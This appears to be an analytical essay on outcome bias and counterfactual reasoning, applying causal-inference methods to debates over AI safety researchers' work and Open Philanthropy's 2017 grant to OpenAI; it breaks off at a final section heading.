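Some philosophers doubt that blame can ignore results altogether. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams each wrote a paper called *Moral Luck* (1976) about cases in which people's moral standing seems to depend on things they could not control. In one of Nagel's cases, people blame a careless driver who kills a child far more than an equally careless driver who meets no child, although the two differ only in luck. Nagel also observed that if the American Revolution had failed bloodily and led to worse repression, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped bring upon their compatriots. He found this hard to reconcile with the belief that people are answerable only for what they control, and did not claim to have resolved the conflict.

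Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, and people would think less of him if he didn't. Similarly, someone who made a sensible grant that led to harm may owe the public an honest account and some effort at repair. None of this makes the decision worse, so a critic cannot use moral luck to show that the funder decided badly.

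Baron and Hershey argue that punishing people more severely for worse consequences generally makes practical sense, because it is hard to find out what someone knew and the severity of the harm is a clue to negligence. A general rule of judging by results may also set clearer precedents. But people who expect punishment for bad results have a reason to refuse good but risky bets and to conceal what they knew, which leaves later critics with less evidence beyond the result. Baron and Hershey advise more caution about judging by results when severe punishment or an important choice depends on the verdict.

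### Ngo's argument from a pattern

Ngo argues against trusting people prone to "pessimization", or producing the opposite of their stated goals. He seems to rely on a pattern rather than any single outcome. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, people who described their work as alignment research scaled up language models and then trained them with human feedback, which made the models more useful as products.

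The three cases are closely connected. Ngo recounts that Geoffrey Irving worked on language models at OpenAI before he moved to DeepMind and started its push to build them, and that Amodei led the scaling of GPT-3 at OpenAI before leaving. If language models turned out to be a faster route to powerful AI than these people expected, that one surprise explains all three results, which should count as little more than one failure. Ngo could answer that the common cause was a habit of self-serving reasoning, in which case the pattern would count against the people involved. But the results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

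The pattern may also omit cases of restraint. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied that at a retreat in early 2023 his colleagues thought of several ways to make language models more capable, and deliberately wrote none of them up. In his view, people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Ngo does credit Anthropic with not releasing its Claude chatbot before ChatGPT, but most such choices never become public. A tally of papers and products will therefore make the field look more harmful than it was.

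Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems, raised the most direct objection in the comments. He agreed that he was following much the same policy as earlier alignment researchers, and that he should abandon it if they had made things worse. But he saw no way to reach that conclusion without assessing whether they had. He thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits of their work were close to zero, when AI systems could plausibly have been more destructive or harder to monitor without it.

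Ngo replied that the assessment requires counterfactuals nobody can judge reliably. He accepted that many things had gone better than expected but thought most of this was luck, and warned against treating it as proof of a good strategy. The warning is sound, but it applies equally to bad outcomes. An argument that attributes good results mostly to luck but bad ones to poor character has outcome bias.

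Other commenters argued over what "pessimization" means. Tom thought it very unclear whether safety researchers had worked against their overall goals, but plausible that they had set back the narrower aim of advancing alignment ahead of capabilities. He expected that alignment would be further along at today's level of capability if they had all refused to work on capabilities. Another commenter objected that this compares the field with an ideal version of itself. Pessimizing a goal, this commenter argued, ordinarily means leaving it worse off than doing nothing would have, and by that test the field had probably helped.

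*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a post about Ngo's use of the concept for activist movements, argues that ordinary failures explain most of the cases and that it is better to study those causes directly. The cause of a failure affects how much to trust the project's leaders afterwards. If a project backfired because its leaders misjudged the market, they can learn about markets. But a general tendency to achieve the opposite of their aims would be a reason to keep them out of every important position, so claiming they have one requires evidence beyond a list of projects that backfired.

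In a later reply, Ngo said his main complaint was the amount of rationalisation in the field, more than the amount of harm. This complaint can largely avoid outcome bias, because a critic can test people's reasons without knowing whether acceleration was bad. For example, Altman's chip plans conflicted with his own argument about hardware. Ngo also points out that people defended language models as safer than reinforcement learning and then applied reinforcement learning to them, which he takes as a sign of insincerity. This evidence is weaker, because someone could fear systems trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning and still accept a modest amount of it on top of a model that had learned from human text.

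Some of Ngo's claims about motives are hard to test. One commenter noted that if a desire for important positions explains why alignment researchers worked on OpenAI's products, it is surprising that Christiano and Jacob Hilton left for a small theoretical research organisation. Ngo answered that the rewards of working at an AI company diminish after a few years, so departures are not very inconsistent with his view. That may be right, but if staying and leaving both fit the theory, neither is much evidence for it.

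Ngo also wants the field to treat appeals to hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by being willing to criticise an employer. A commenter agreed that rationalisation was probably common, but thought such a strict norm would demand too much conformity and rule out too many promising strategies. The norm would also have to apply to critics, since calling a bet net-negative also relies on a hard-to-evaluate counterfactual.

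Withholding power requires less proof than blame does. A funder who is only 54% confident that someone's last decision was careful may sensibly choose another candidate for a job that could affect everyone, without blaming the first. That choice still depends on the other candidates. Ngo writes that he knows of no other community of similar size that could avoid being corrupted by so much power, though he thinks plenty are wise enough not to seek it.

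## How can anyone estimate what would have happened without the bet?

Long before the AI safety field existed, statisticians and historians were working on ways to judge claims about what would have happened otherwise. Their methods rarely give a precise answer about a single event, but they can show which estimates are credible and which facts would change them.

### Nobody observes both worlds

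Measuring a bet's effect as the difference between the world with it and the world without it follows a statistical model that Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) gave the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" to the fact that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. *Problem of causal inference* illustrates this with a patient called Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment but only one with a new operation. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four years but never learn that she would have lived only one with the operation.

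Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which depend on assumptions nobody can test directly. One is to assume that a thing behaves the same way each time. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on can conclude that the switch caused it, because the room would presumably have stayed dark otherwise. That inference fails if the light has been going on and off by itself. Comparing the AI industry before and after a 2017 grant has the same weakness, since hardware, investment and research were changing anyway.

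The other way is to compare averages across many cases, ideally after assigning the treatment at random. This can show the average effect on a group but not the effect on any one member. Suppose a foundation ran such an experiment on its grants and found that they did 2 units of good on average. That would be true if every grant did 2 units of good, but also if 60% did 10 units of good and 40% did 10 units of harm. The average would not show whether the grant to OpenAI did good or harm. In any case, no foundation has made a hundred comparable grants to young AI companies.

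Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to an alternative. "Without the grant" could mean that the funder kept the money or spent it on something else. In a comment on Ngo's *What just happened?*, Wei Dai notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group associated with Yudkowsky, planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team. More money for MIRI in 2016 would have supported that plan. A critic who thinks the plan was dangerous could regard the OpenAI grant as worse than spending nothing but better than giving the same money to MIRI.

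Verdicts on whole organisations are ambiguous in the same way. If OpenAI had never existed, its researchers might have left AI or done much the same work at Google. Two people can agree on every fact about OpenAI and still disagree about its effect because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

### Would someone else have done it anyway?

For a research method or a new technology, the estimate depends heavily on replaceability, meaning whether someone else would have done the same thing anyway, and how soon. The classic evidence comes from discoveries that several people made independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*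 (1961) that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He suggested that many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because rivals gave up once they learned that somebody had beaten them.

These cases are good evidence that many discoveries did not depend on any one person, but much weaker evidence about when someone else would have made them. For example, Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, and it had little influence until other botanists reached similar results 34 years later, in 1900.

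The recorded gaps between discoverers can also be misleadingly short, for the reason Merton gave. Suppose that after each discovery, the next team would need five more years on average, with a constant chance of success at any moment. News of the discovery takes a year to spread, and rivals stop work when they hear it. Historians will then record a second discoverer only if one succeeds within that year, which happens in about 18% of cases (1 − e<sup>−1/5</sup>). The gap in those cases would average just under six months. Someone who estimated replaceability from them would conclude that the next team was about six months behind, when the true average was five years.

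A replacement may also differ from the original. Zhao's *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* describes Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* (2013), a history of a world in which Darwin never lived. Bowler concludes that theories of evolution would still have emerged, but with a smaller role for natural selection, or none. Similarly, someone other than the alignment researchers might have built a popular chatbot, but with a different training method or less concern for safety.

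Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is an example of independent discovery in AI. Ngo reports in *What just happened?* that Janus, an independent researcher, knew about the technique more than a year before it became mainstream. As Ngo understands it, Janus did not publicise it widely for fear of speeding up capabilities. Other people found and spread it anyway, so her decision delayed its general use by at most the time between her discovery and theirs.

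A rival's later success is weaker evidence that the original lab was replaceable if the rival learned from it. According to Ngo, senior scientists at DeepMind favoured training AI in virtual environments and paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. That changed when Irving arrived from OpenAI, knowing that his former employer had already built models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, although he could not say so explicitly. DeepMind's language models are therefore weak evidence of what DeepMind would have done if OpenAI had never existed. The time a follower takes to catch up tends to understate how much the leader's absence would have delayed progress, because the follower has seen that the approach works.

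People still disagree about how replaceable OpenAI was. In a passage from *Empire of AI* that Ngo quotes, the journalist Karen Hao argues that the race to build enormous models could only have started at OpenAI, because of its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks she gives too little weight to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, which meant that more organisations could have afforded to build large language models.

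Even if Ngo is right about that, the delay could have been long. Suppose the cost of a given model halves every two years. If the next organisation willing to build it would spend only a quarter as much as OpenAI did, the cost would have to halve twice, which would take four years. If it would spend half as much, the delay would be two years. So an estimate of the delay depends on how much others were willing to pay, which can't be inferred from the price of computing.

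### When the evidence doesn't fix the sign

Suppose a safety bet produces 6 units of benefit but brings a dangerous technology forward by d months, and each of those months causes 1 unit of harm. The bet's net effect is 6 − d, so it is net-negative if d is greater than 6.

| Months brought forward (d) | Effect of the bet |
|---|---|
| 1 | +5 |
| 3 | +3 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 12 | −6 |
| 24 | −18 |

If the evidence shows only that d is between 1 and 24 months, the effect is between +5 and −18. The expected effect depends on how likely each delay is. It is −6.5 if the possible delays average 12.5 months, the midpoint of the range, but it could be positive if short delays were much more likely than long ones.

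Economists call this partial identification. Charles Manski, who did much to develop the theory, recommends reporting the whole range of estimates that the data and credible assumptions allow, rather than a single number, and then showing how each further assumption narrows that range. Stronger assumptions narrow it more, but fewer people have reason to believe the result.

Without assumptions, the observed outcome of a single case cannot show whether the bet helped or harmed. Suppose outcomes range from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best, and the outcome with the bet is 0.3. The outcome without it could have been anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's effect could be anything from −0.7 to +0.3. If the outcome with the bet had been 0.9, the range would be −0.1 to +0.9. The range always includes zero, so even when the outcome is terrible, things might have been just as bad without the bet.

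Knowing the sign of the effect doesn't require knowing d exactly. If a rival's records showed that it was independently on course to release the same technology three months later, the effect would be at least +3. If they showed that every capable rival had rejected the approach and would have needed at least a year to change course, the effect would be −6 or worse. Such records would be more useful than further argument about whether progress in AI is inevitable.

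But the delay d is rarely the only unknown. Suppose the benefit could be anywhere from 3 to 12 units and the harm anywhere from 0.5 to 2 units a month. The bet becomes net-negative when d exceeds 1.5 months if the benefit is low and the harm high, or 24 months if the benefit is high and the harm low. Even if d were known to be exactly 10 months, the net effect could be anywhere from −17 to +7 units. According to the overhang argument, some months of acceleration might even reduce the risk, so the monthly harm could be negative.

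### Tests for a credible counterfactual

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that anyone who makes a causal claim about a single event can either look for other real cases in which the supposed cause was absent or imagine the same case without it. Many historians have dismissed imagined cases as speculation, but Fearon shows that comparisons of real cases also depend on counterfactuals unless the researcher assigned the treatment at random, because the researcher must assume that the cases would otherwise have been alike. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) contends that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, because the strength of both depends on their assumptions, logic and fit with the evidence.

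Fearon argues that an imagined case gains support from historical facts and from general principles that people have reason to believe independently of the claim. One of his examples is Stephen Van Evera's argument that a "cult of the offensive", the widespread belief among European leaders that whoever attacked first would have a great advantage, helped cause the First World War. Van Evera concludes that if rational leaders had known how strong defence really was, they would have felt less pressure to mobilise first, and the crisis of July 1914 would probably have stayed a minor dispute between Austria and Serbia.

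*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments, including the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to change as few well-established facts as possible. Fearon similarly expects counterfactuals about specific decisions to be easier to defend than those about forces as large as nationalism, partly because historical records often show that leaders considered other choices. By the minimal-rewrite rule, "Open Philanthropy turned down the 2017 grant" is a better starting point than "nobody ever worried about AI". The first requires only one funder to decide differently, whereas the second would change many people's careers and perhaps the founding of several companies.

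The imagined change must also be compatible with everything else the argument holds fixed, a condition philosophers call cotenability. Scott Sagan raised roughly this objection to Van Evera's scenario. He argued that if the great powers had planned only for defence, they might have been unable to make credible threats on behalf of their allies, and war could have started in another way. A critic who imagines a world without Anthropic faces a similar objection. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the critic can't remove the company and leave OpenAI's staff unchanged. The founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or made it faster.

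A long chain of guesses is another weakness. If a story needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, chance of being true. With ten steps, the chance falls to about 11%. Adding detail makes a story less likely to be true, even though it also makes the story easier to picture.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, shows how quickly the steps accumulate when it asks how safety advocates could have prevented a race between AI companies. In its scenario, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would have had to agree to pause together once their models passed a shared danger threshold. Getting OpenAI to commit would probably have required outside pressure. Other companies were also close behind. In July 2024, a model that Meta had released openly was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5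 Sonnet on a capabilities index from the research organisation Epoch AI. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 tied with OpenAI's o3. So the agreement would eventually have had to include Meta and xAI, or allow its members to keep pace with them. Someone who blames the field for failing to arrange a pause has to make each of these steps believable, though the difficulty doesn't prove that a pause was impossible.

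The philosopher Jon Elster raised a deeper difficulty, which Fearon discusses. To estimate how much railways contributed to American economic growth in the nineteenth century, someone might ask whether inventors would have developed the petrol engine sooner without them. Answering would take a theory that predicts when inventions appear, but such a theory might also imply that railways had to appear when they did. In that case, the theory would rule out a world without railways. Similarly, someone who claims to know that a rival would have developed RLHF within six months may be relying on a theory of progress under which the original work was inevitable too.

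Fearon replies that it doesn't matter whether the original event was inevitable, because an event can be the inevitable result of one thing and still cause another. He asks instead whether removing the event would also require changing other things that affect the outcome. On this view, a defender of the OpenAI grant can't win the argument just by saying that the funder was always going to make the grant.

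### Excuses and accusations

People usually have a motive beyond curiosity when they make counterfactual claims. The political scientist Jack S. Levy observes that leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters that other choices would have brought, and that they also use counterfactuals to distance themselves from policies that failed. Such claims are convenient for both purposes because nobody can observe what would have happened.

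In AI, the usual excuse is that someone else would have done it. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that people inside AI companies used "extremely motivated reasoning" about worlds in which their own work never happened. The future could go many ways, so someone who wants to do a piece of work can focus on the ones in which it helps. Ngo does not remember exactly how OpenAI's staff justified launching ChatGPT in safety terms, but he expects they reasoned that someone else would otherwise launch something similar. He says the people most likely to do so were also alignment researchers making the same excuse.

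Such an excuse can be true of everyone who makes it and still mislead. Suppose three safety-minded teams release the same dangerous technology one month apart, and nobody else could release it until two years after the first team. Each release brings 6 units of benefit, and each month that the technology arrives early does 1 unit of harm. If only the first team had held back, the technology would have arrived a month later, so its release had an effect of 6 − 1 = +5. If only one of the other two had held back, the technology would have arrived no later, so each of their releases had an effect of +6. But if all three had held back, it would have arrived 24 months later, so their combined effect is 18 − 24 = −6.

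Each team can truthfully claim that its release did good, even though the three together did harm. If the other two teams would have gone ahead regardless, a team that held back alone would only have lost 5 or 6 units of benefit. But in a small field whose members share funders, read the same arguments and move between the same companies, one team's decision is likely to influence the others. Ngo therefore advises people to act as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves. He compares clever arguments about marginal effects to a promise to invest in a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. In both cases, the difficulty is that other people are making closely connected decisions, and anyone who joins in makes the bubble bigger.

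Critics have a matching argument, that the bet caused everything bad that followed. Fearon discusses an old version, Pascal's remark that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, the face of the earth would have changed, because Mark Antony might not have fallen in love with her. Perhaps the First World War would then never have happened, but it would be odd to say that her nose caused the war.

Fearon suggests that a cause should make an outcome substantially more likely, as well as being necessary for it. The shape of Cleopatra's nose may have been necessary for a world war nearly two thousand years later, but the chance of that war given her nose was still close to zero. A widespread belief in striking first, by contrast, made war much more likely. A critic of the OpenAI grant should likewise show that it made a dangerous race noticeably more probable, not just that the actual race can be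 traced back to it. Otherwise the critic would also have to blame whoever introduced OpenAI's founders to each other and every teacher who got one of them interested in computers.

Holland's distinction between the effects of causes and the causes of effects also applies here. A critic who works backwards from today's race will find many things that affected its course, and can blame whichever one was the work of someone they already distrust. A critic who starts from one bet and asks what difference it made has less freedom to choose the culprit.

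### Tracing costs and benefits equally far

One commenter on *What just happened?* said that people can conclude that speeding everything up makes it safer only through "a kind of accounting fraud", in which they take credit for the good effects of their work but treat the bad ones as inevitable. Another called this ungenerous, replying that counterfactual accounting applies to good and bad effects alike and that even a safety-focused lab would have to keep up with the most advanced models to have much influence. That may be a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't cancel the harm of building them.

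The bounds example has this asymmetry because it assumes that nobody else would ever have provided the 6 units of benefit, but that the technology would have arrived anyway. Suppose instead that the same rival would have provided both d months later. The bet then brings the benefit forward too, and each month of having it early might be worth 0.5 units. The effect becomes 0.5d − d = −0.5d, which is −0.5 for a delay of one month and −12 for a delay of 24. The bet now does less harm if the rival would have followed sooner, but no value of d makes it beneficial.

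Safety benefits are sometimes harder to replace than capability gains. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable, and weaker ones to study dangers that may not appear for years. But companies also want reliable products that they understand, so they would probably have done some of the safety research anyway. Someone who claims that the benefits depended on the bet while the harms did not should have separate evidence for each claim.

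The same problem arises with capacity-building, the work of recruiting and training people for AI safety and spreading its ideas. Some critics hold it responsible for the AI companies that its ideas inspired and its recruits joined. If they trace its effects that far, they must also count distant benefits, such as a long public record of taking the danger seriously and a body of thought for governments to draw on. Suppose the trainees' research is worth +2, the companies −10 and the distant benefits +9. Counting all three gives +1, but a critic who leaves out the distant benefits gets −8, and a defender who leaves out the companies gets +11.

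The total can also hide large differences between programmes. One that sends graduates to companies that reward them for building stronger models may do harm, while another that helps people understand the risks does good. A net-negative total for capacity-building would then be a poor guide to which programmes to close.

*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* makes a similar point about research priorities. Some people argue that research to prevent astronomical-scale suffering makes little difference now, because humans could delegate it to safe AI systems later. The post replies that AI companies also plan to delegate much alignment research to AI, so today's alignment research should be discounted in the same way. There is reason to be suspicious of such an argument when people use it to discount only the work of others.

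### Credit for steps not taken

Holding back a technology does good if bringing it forward would do harm, even if holding it back earns almost no credit. Kulveit's group in Prague left some ideas unwritten, including giving models space to work through problems and building software around models so that they could act on their own. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Kulveit says that if the group had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and getting funding from 2023 to 2025, though its funding has since improved.

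Claims to have held back a dangerous idea are hard to check. One commenter noted that anyone can claim to have refrained from doing something. Another suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of the idea, which its inventor could later use to prove that they had it first. But someone who had considered this for their own ideas said that proving an idea was any good would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, for something they never meant to use. Another commenter guessed that having an idea is only a small part of making an advance. If so, a researcher who keeps a rough idea private may be holding back very little.

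The harm of publishing an idea and the value of withholding it both depend on how long someone else would have taken to publish it. If a rival would have published it a month later, withholding it delays it by only a month. A critic who says that publishing an idea did enormous harm because nobody else was close to it should therefore give enormous credit to anyone who withheld a similarly rare idea. A defender who says the idea was about to appear anyway can't also claim much credit for the papers they withheld, if rivals were just as close to those.

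Ngo expects that groups which reward people for steps they didn't take, or for turning down tempting jobs, will be more effective in the long run. One commenter thought it would be more practical to charge people for the harm they do, as a government taxes pollution, and hoped somebody would try to quantify the harm from speeding up the race. Setting the charge would require estimating how much later the technology would otherwise have come. An error in that estimate would either excuse people who sped things up or punish useful safety work that made almost no difference to the pace.

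## Was Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI a bad bet?

In March 2017, before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for recommending a $30 million grant to the laboratory over three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit just over a year old.

### What the funder wrote before the outcome

The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

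Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best fits. Such labs could give safety researchers good jobs, make their field respectable and influence policy once powerful AI was near. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, it was fairly likely that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than any group working only on risk.

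The forecast about OpenAI's importance has held up well, but that doesn't settle whether the grant was a good bet. If OpenAI was going to matter that much, influence over it was very valuable, but any harm from making it stronger or faster was also large.

Open Philanthropy's clearest doubt was about openness. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI broadly. The funder thought this might reduce risk or might increase it, for example if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse. It added that, given OpenAI's more recent statements, it no longer saw any clear disagreement. The founders had already privately moved away from full openness. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) quotes a January 2016 message in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever proposed sharing less as the laboratory got closer to building AI. Elon Musk, another co-founder, agreed.

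Open Philanthropy did not discuss, in the main text of its grant page, the risk that its money would speed up AI or that OpenAI would turn to investors. It may have considered both. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its full thinking on the size of the grant. Still, acceleration is the obvious objection to funding a laboratory that worked mostly on advancing AI, and Open Philanthropy could have addressed it in a sentence without embarrassing anyone.

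Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views. That advice was sound, since both laboratories went on to lead the field. But it was harder to judge whether OpenAI's leaders would keep their promises. Advisers who worked for those leaders knew more than outsiders did, but also had more reason to think well of them. Open Philanthropy also consulted other laboratories and safety organisations.

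A narrower grant was possible, since OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support together with the partnership. A critic can therefore compare the grant with a smaller one restricted to safety, as well as with no grant.

### Founding, funding and leaving the board

Critics often conflate three decisions that different people made years apart. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that the harm outweighs everything else the people involved have done. The launch was in December 2015, fifteen months before the grant.

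OpenAI's own court filing supports part of his charge. It describes a dinner in July 2015 where several founders discussed whether a new project could become and stay competitive with DeepMind, so they were adding a competitor on purpose. They also had a safety reason, which appears in emails released in Musk's lawsuit against the company. In a September 2017 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Both men shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's leader could use AGI to gain absolute power.

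Some people who worry about extinction think the launch did good. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) calls OpenAI a net-positive influence, mainly because its helpful but fallible products let the public discuss AI in concrete terms. OpenAI's overall effect doesn't settle whether the grant did good or harm, because the laboratory already existed. Even if OpenAI has been a disaster, the grant could have reduced the risk by making it slightly more careful.

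Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, as his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

Some defenders of the grant think the real mistake was losing the seats. A critic who blames the 2017 decision for that loss would have to show that Open Philanthropy should have known how easily it could lose its influence. The disclosed ties were a warning that one person's relationships could complicate the partnership, but nobody could have known in 2017 that Karnofsky's fiancée would help start a competitor.

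### The critics' case and Karnofsky's defence

In an online debate in 2024, one critic argued that OpenAI was neglecting safety and that this had always been the default outcome, because people rarely turn down enormous profits and power. The critic concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any part in AI safety decisions again.

Others objected that OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017 and that Open Philanthropy had paid for influence, not for faster research. The critic replied that people in non-profits also seek wealth and power. The critic also complained, more narrowly, that the board seat had achieved little, that the partnership had made OpenAI look safer than it was and had led people to work there, and that the money might have brought powerful AI closer.

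The argument about incentives is the critic's best one, because anyone could have made it in 2017 without knowing what OpenAI would do. A funder who expected OpenAI's leaders to face enormous temptation could sensibly have refused the grant or asked for protection, such as a binding promise to remain a non-profit. Open Philanthropy mentioned no such condition in its account of the grant.

Few critics have produced a dated prediction. One participant in the debate said he had argued publicly since 2018 that trying to influence AI companies from within would fail because of their incentives. That was too late to inform the 2017 grant, but in time for any decision about renewing it. Some people criticized the grant when it was announced, but their complaints count as predictions only if they named the harm that followed.

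Karnofsky defended the grant in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview published in January 2023. He accepted that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he said OpenAI had set some important precedents, and guessed that it cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He added that the grant was "a completely different thing" from OpenAI as a whole, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

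The distinction is right, but it means he has to defend two counterfactuals. He would need evidence about OpenAI's likely replacement to show that OpenAI was better, and he offered only a guess. He also gave no example of a decision that the board seat changed, which he would need to show that the grant did good. He said that Open Philanthropy tries hard to understand the downsides of its large grants, but the public record from 2017 doesn't show that it did so for acceleration, the downside he himself raised.

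### What the money changed

How much the $30 million mattered depends on how much other funding OpenAI had. According to OpenAI (2024), its non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or about $135 million in total. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* puts Musk's contribution at about $38 million, given between December 2015 and May 2017. The last two figures in the table come from OpenAI's court filing.

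| Sum of money | Amount | The grant as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's donations | about $38 million | 79% |
| All donations to the non-profit | about $135 million | 22% |
| Microsoft's investment in 2019 | $1 billion | 3% |
| Founders' estimate of the cost of building AGI | $10 billion | 0.3% |

The grant was large for OpenAI's early years, though tiny compared with what came later. According to one critic, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. If that is right, OpenAI spent about $32 million that year, and the grant's first payment of $10 million would have covered almost a third of it.

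Without Open Philanthropy's grant, other donors might have provided much of the money. When Musk withheld funds in late 2017, the investor Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations. In September 2017, Altman reportedly saw a definite path to raising tens of millions of dollars in donations, while Brockman and Sutskever thought hundreds of millions were possible. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that there was an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. But fundraisers tend to be hopeful, and Open Philanthropy's support may have reassured other donors.

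The grant probably gave OpenAI at least some money it would not otherwise have had, even though Musk had said he would cover whatever other people did not provide of a $1 billion commitment. Had he done so, the grant would only have saved him $30 million, but he gave less than 5% of the full sum. If investors had supplied the grant money instead, OpenAI might have turned commercial sooner.

On the rough assumptions below, the grant brought powerful AI forward by about two weeks. Two payments of $10 million fell due before OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019. At the 2017 rate of spending, that $20 million covered about 7.6 months of OpenAI's work. If other people would have replaced three quarters of the money, the grant paid for an extra 1.9 months. Rivals were working on AI too, so a month's delay at OpenAI might have delayed the field by only a quarter of a month.

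The estimate depends most on how much of the grant other donors would have replaced. If they had replaced none of it, the same method gives about two months. The method could also understate the effect if the grant kept OpenAI from losing its best researchers at a critical moment, since a laboratory may never recover from that loss.

### What the seat and the endorsement changed

A single director can change a board's decision by casting a deciding vote, persuading others, or learning something in time to act on it. At one point Karnofsky was one of six directors who did not work for OpenAI. Board meetings are private, so the public can't tell how often he did any of these things.

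In one of the emails, dated 22 September 2017, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, told him that according to Altman, "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, with no firm commitment. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes "Holden" to be Karnofsky, which fits his role on the board. The report reached Musk through Altman and Zilis, at least one of whom had an interest in the negotiations.

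If the report is accurate, Karnofsky was using his position much as the grant's supporters would have hoped. It is less clear that he changed anything. Brockman and Sutskever's talks with Musk over control had collapsed, and they had already told Zilis that morning that they wanted to keep the non-profit. In 2019 the board approved a for-profit arm anyway, but with investors' returns capped and the non-profit in control. Pressure from Karnofsky could have helped produce those limits, or the founders could have wanted them all along.

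Even $100 million might not have kept OpenAI a non-profit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says that Brockman and Sutskever were open to staying a non-profit if OpenAI could raise enough money. But the founders thought they would need billions of dollars a year.

Open Philanthropy could have had some of the board seat's benefits without making the grant. Two of its advisers already worked at OpenAI, and Christiano led alignment research there from 2017, so it could have talked to them anyway. The grant added a formal vote, access to board papers and a regular place at staff meetings, which Karnofsky planned to attend about once a week.

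The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. People who trusted Open Philanthropy could take the partnership as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work. One defender of the grant estimates that such people brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, but thinks the grant was not responsible for most of them being there. If the endorsement accounted for 5% of their effect, it brought powerful AI forward by nine days to about eight weeks. The people it attracted also did safety work, and the same defender thinks their presence was probably good on balance.

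Adding two weeks for the money gives a total acceleration of roughly three to ten weeks. If each month of acceleration raised the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, the grant would have added between about 0.015 and 0.045 points. If Karnofsky had a one-in-fifty chance of changing a decision in a way that reduced the risk by two points, his seat would have lowered the expected risk by 0.04 points, which is within that range. These inputs are guesses, and modest changes to any of them would reverse the sign of the grant's net effect.

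Defenders and critics also disagree about how much faster the AI race could get before the harm outweighed the benefit of a more alignment-focused OpenAI. One defender said it would be an amazingly good trade if the grant made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A critic thought the extra focus would not be worth even a 0.1% increase in speed, but was unsure and open to changing sides. Neither could measure the value of a more safety-minded OpenAI.

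### What later events add

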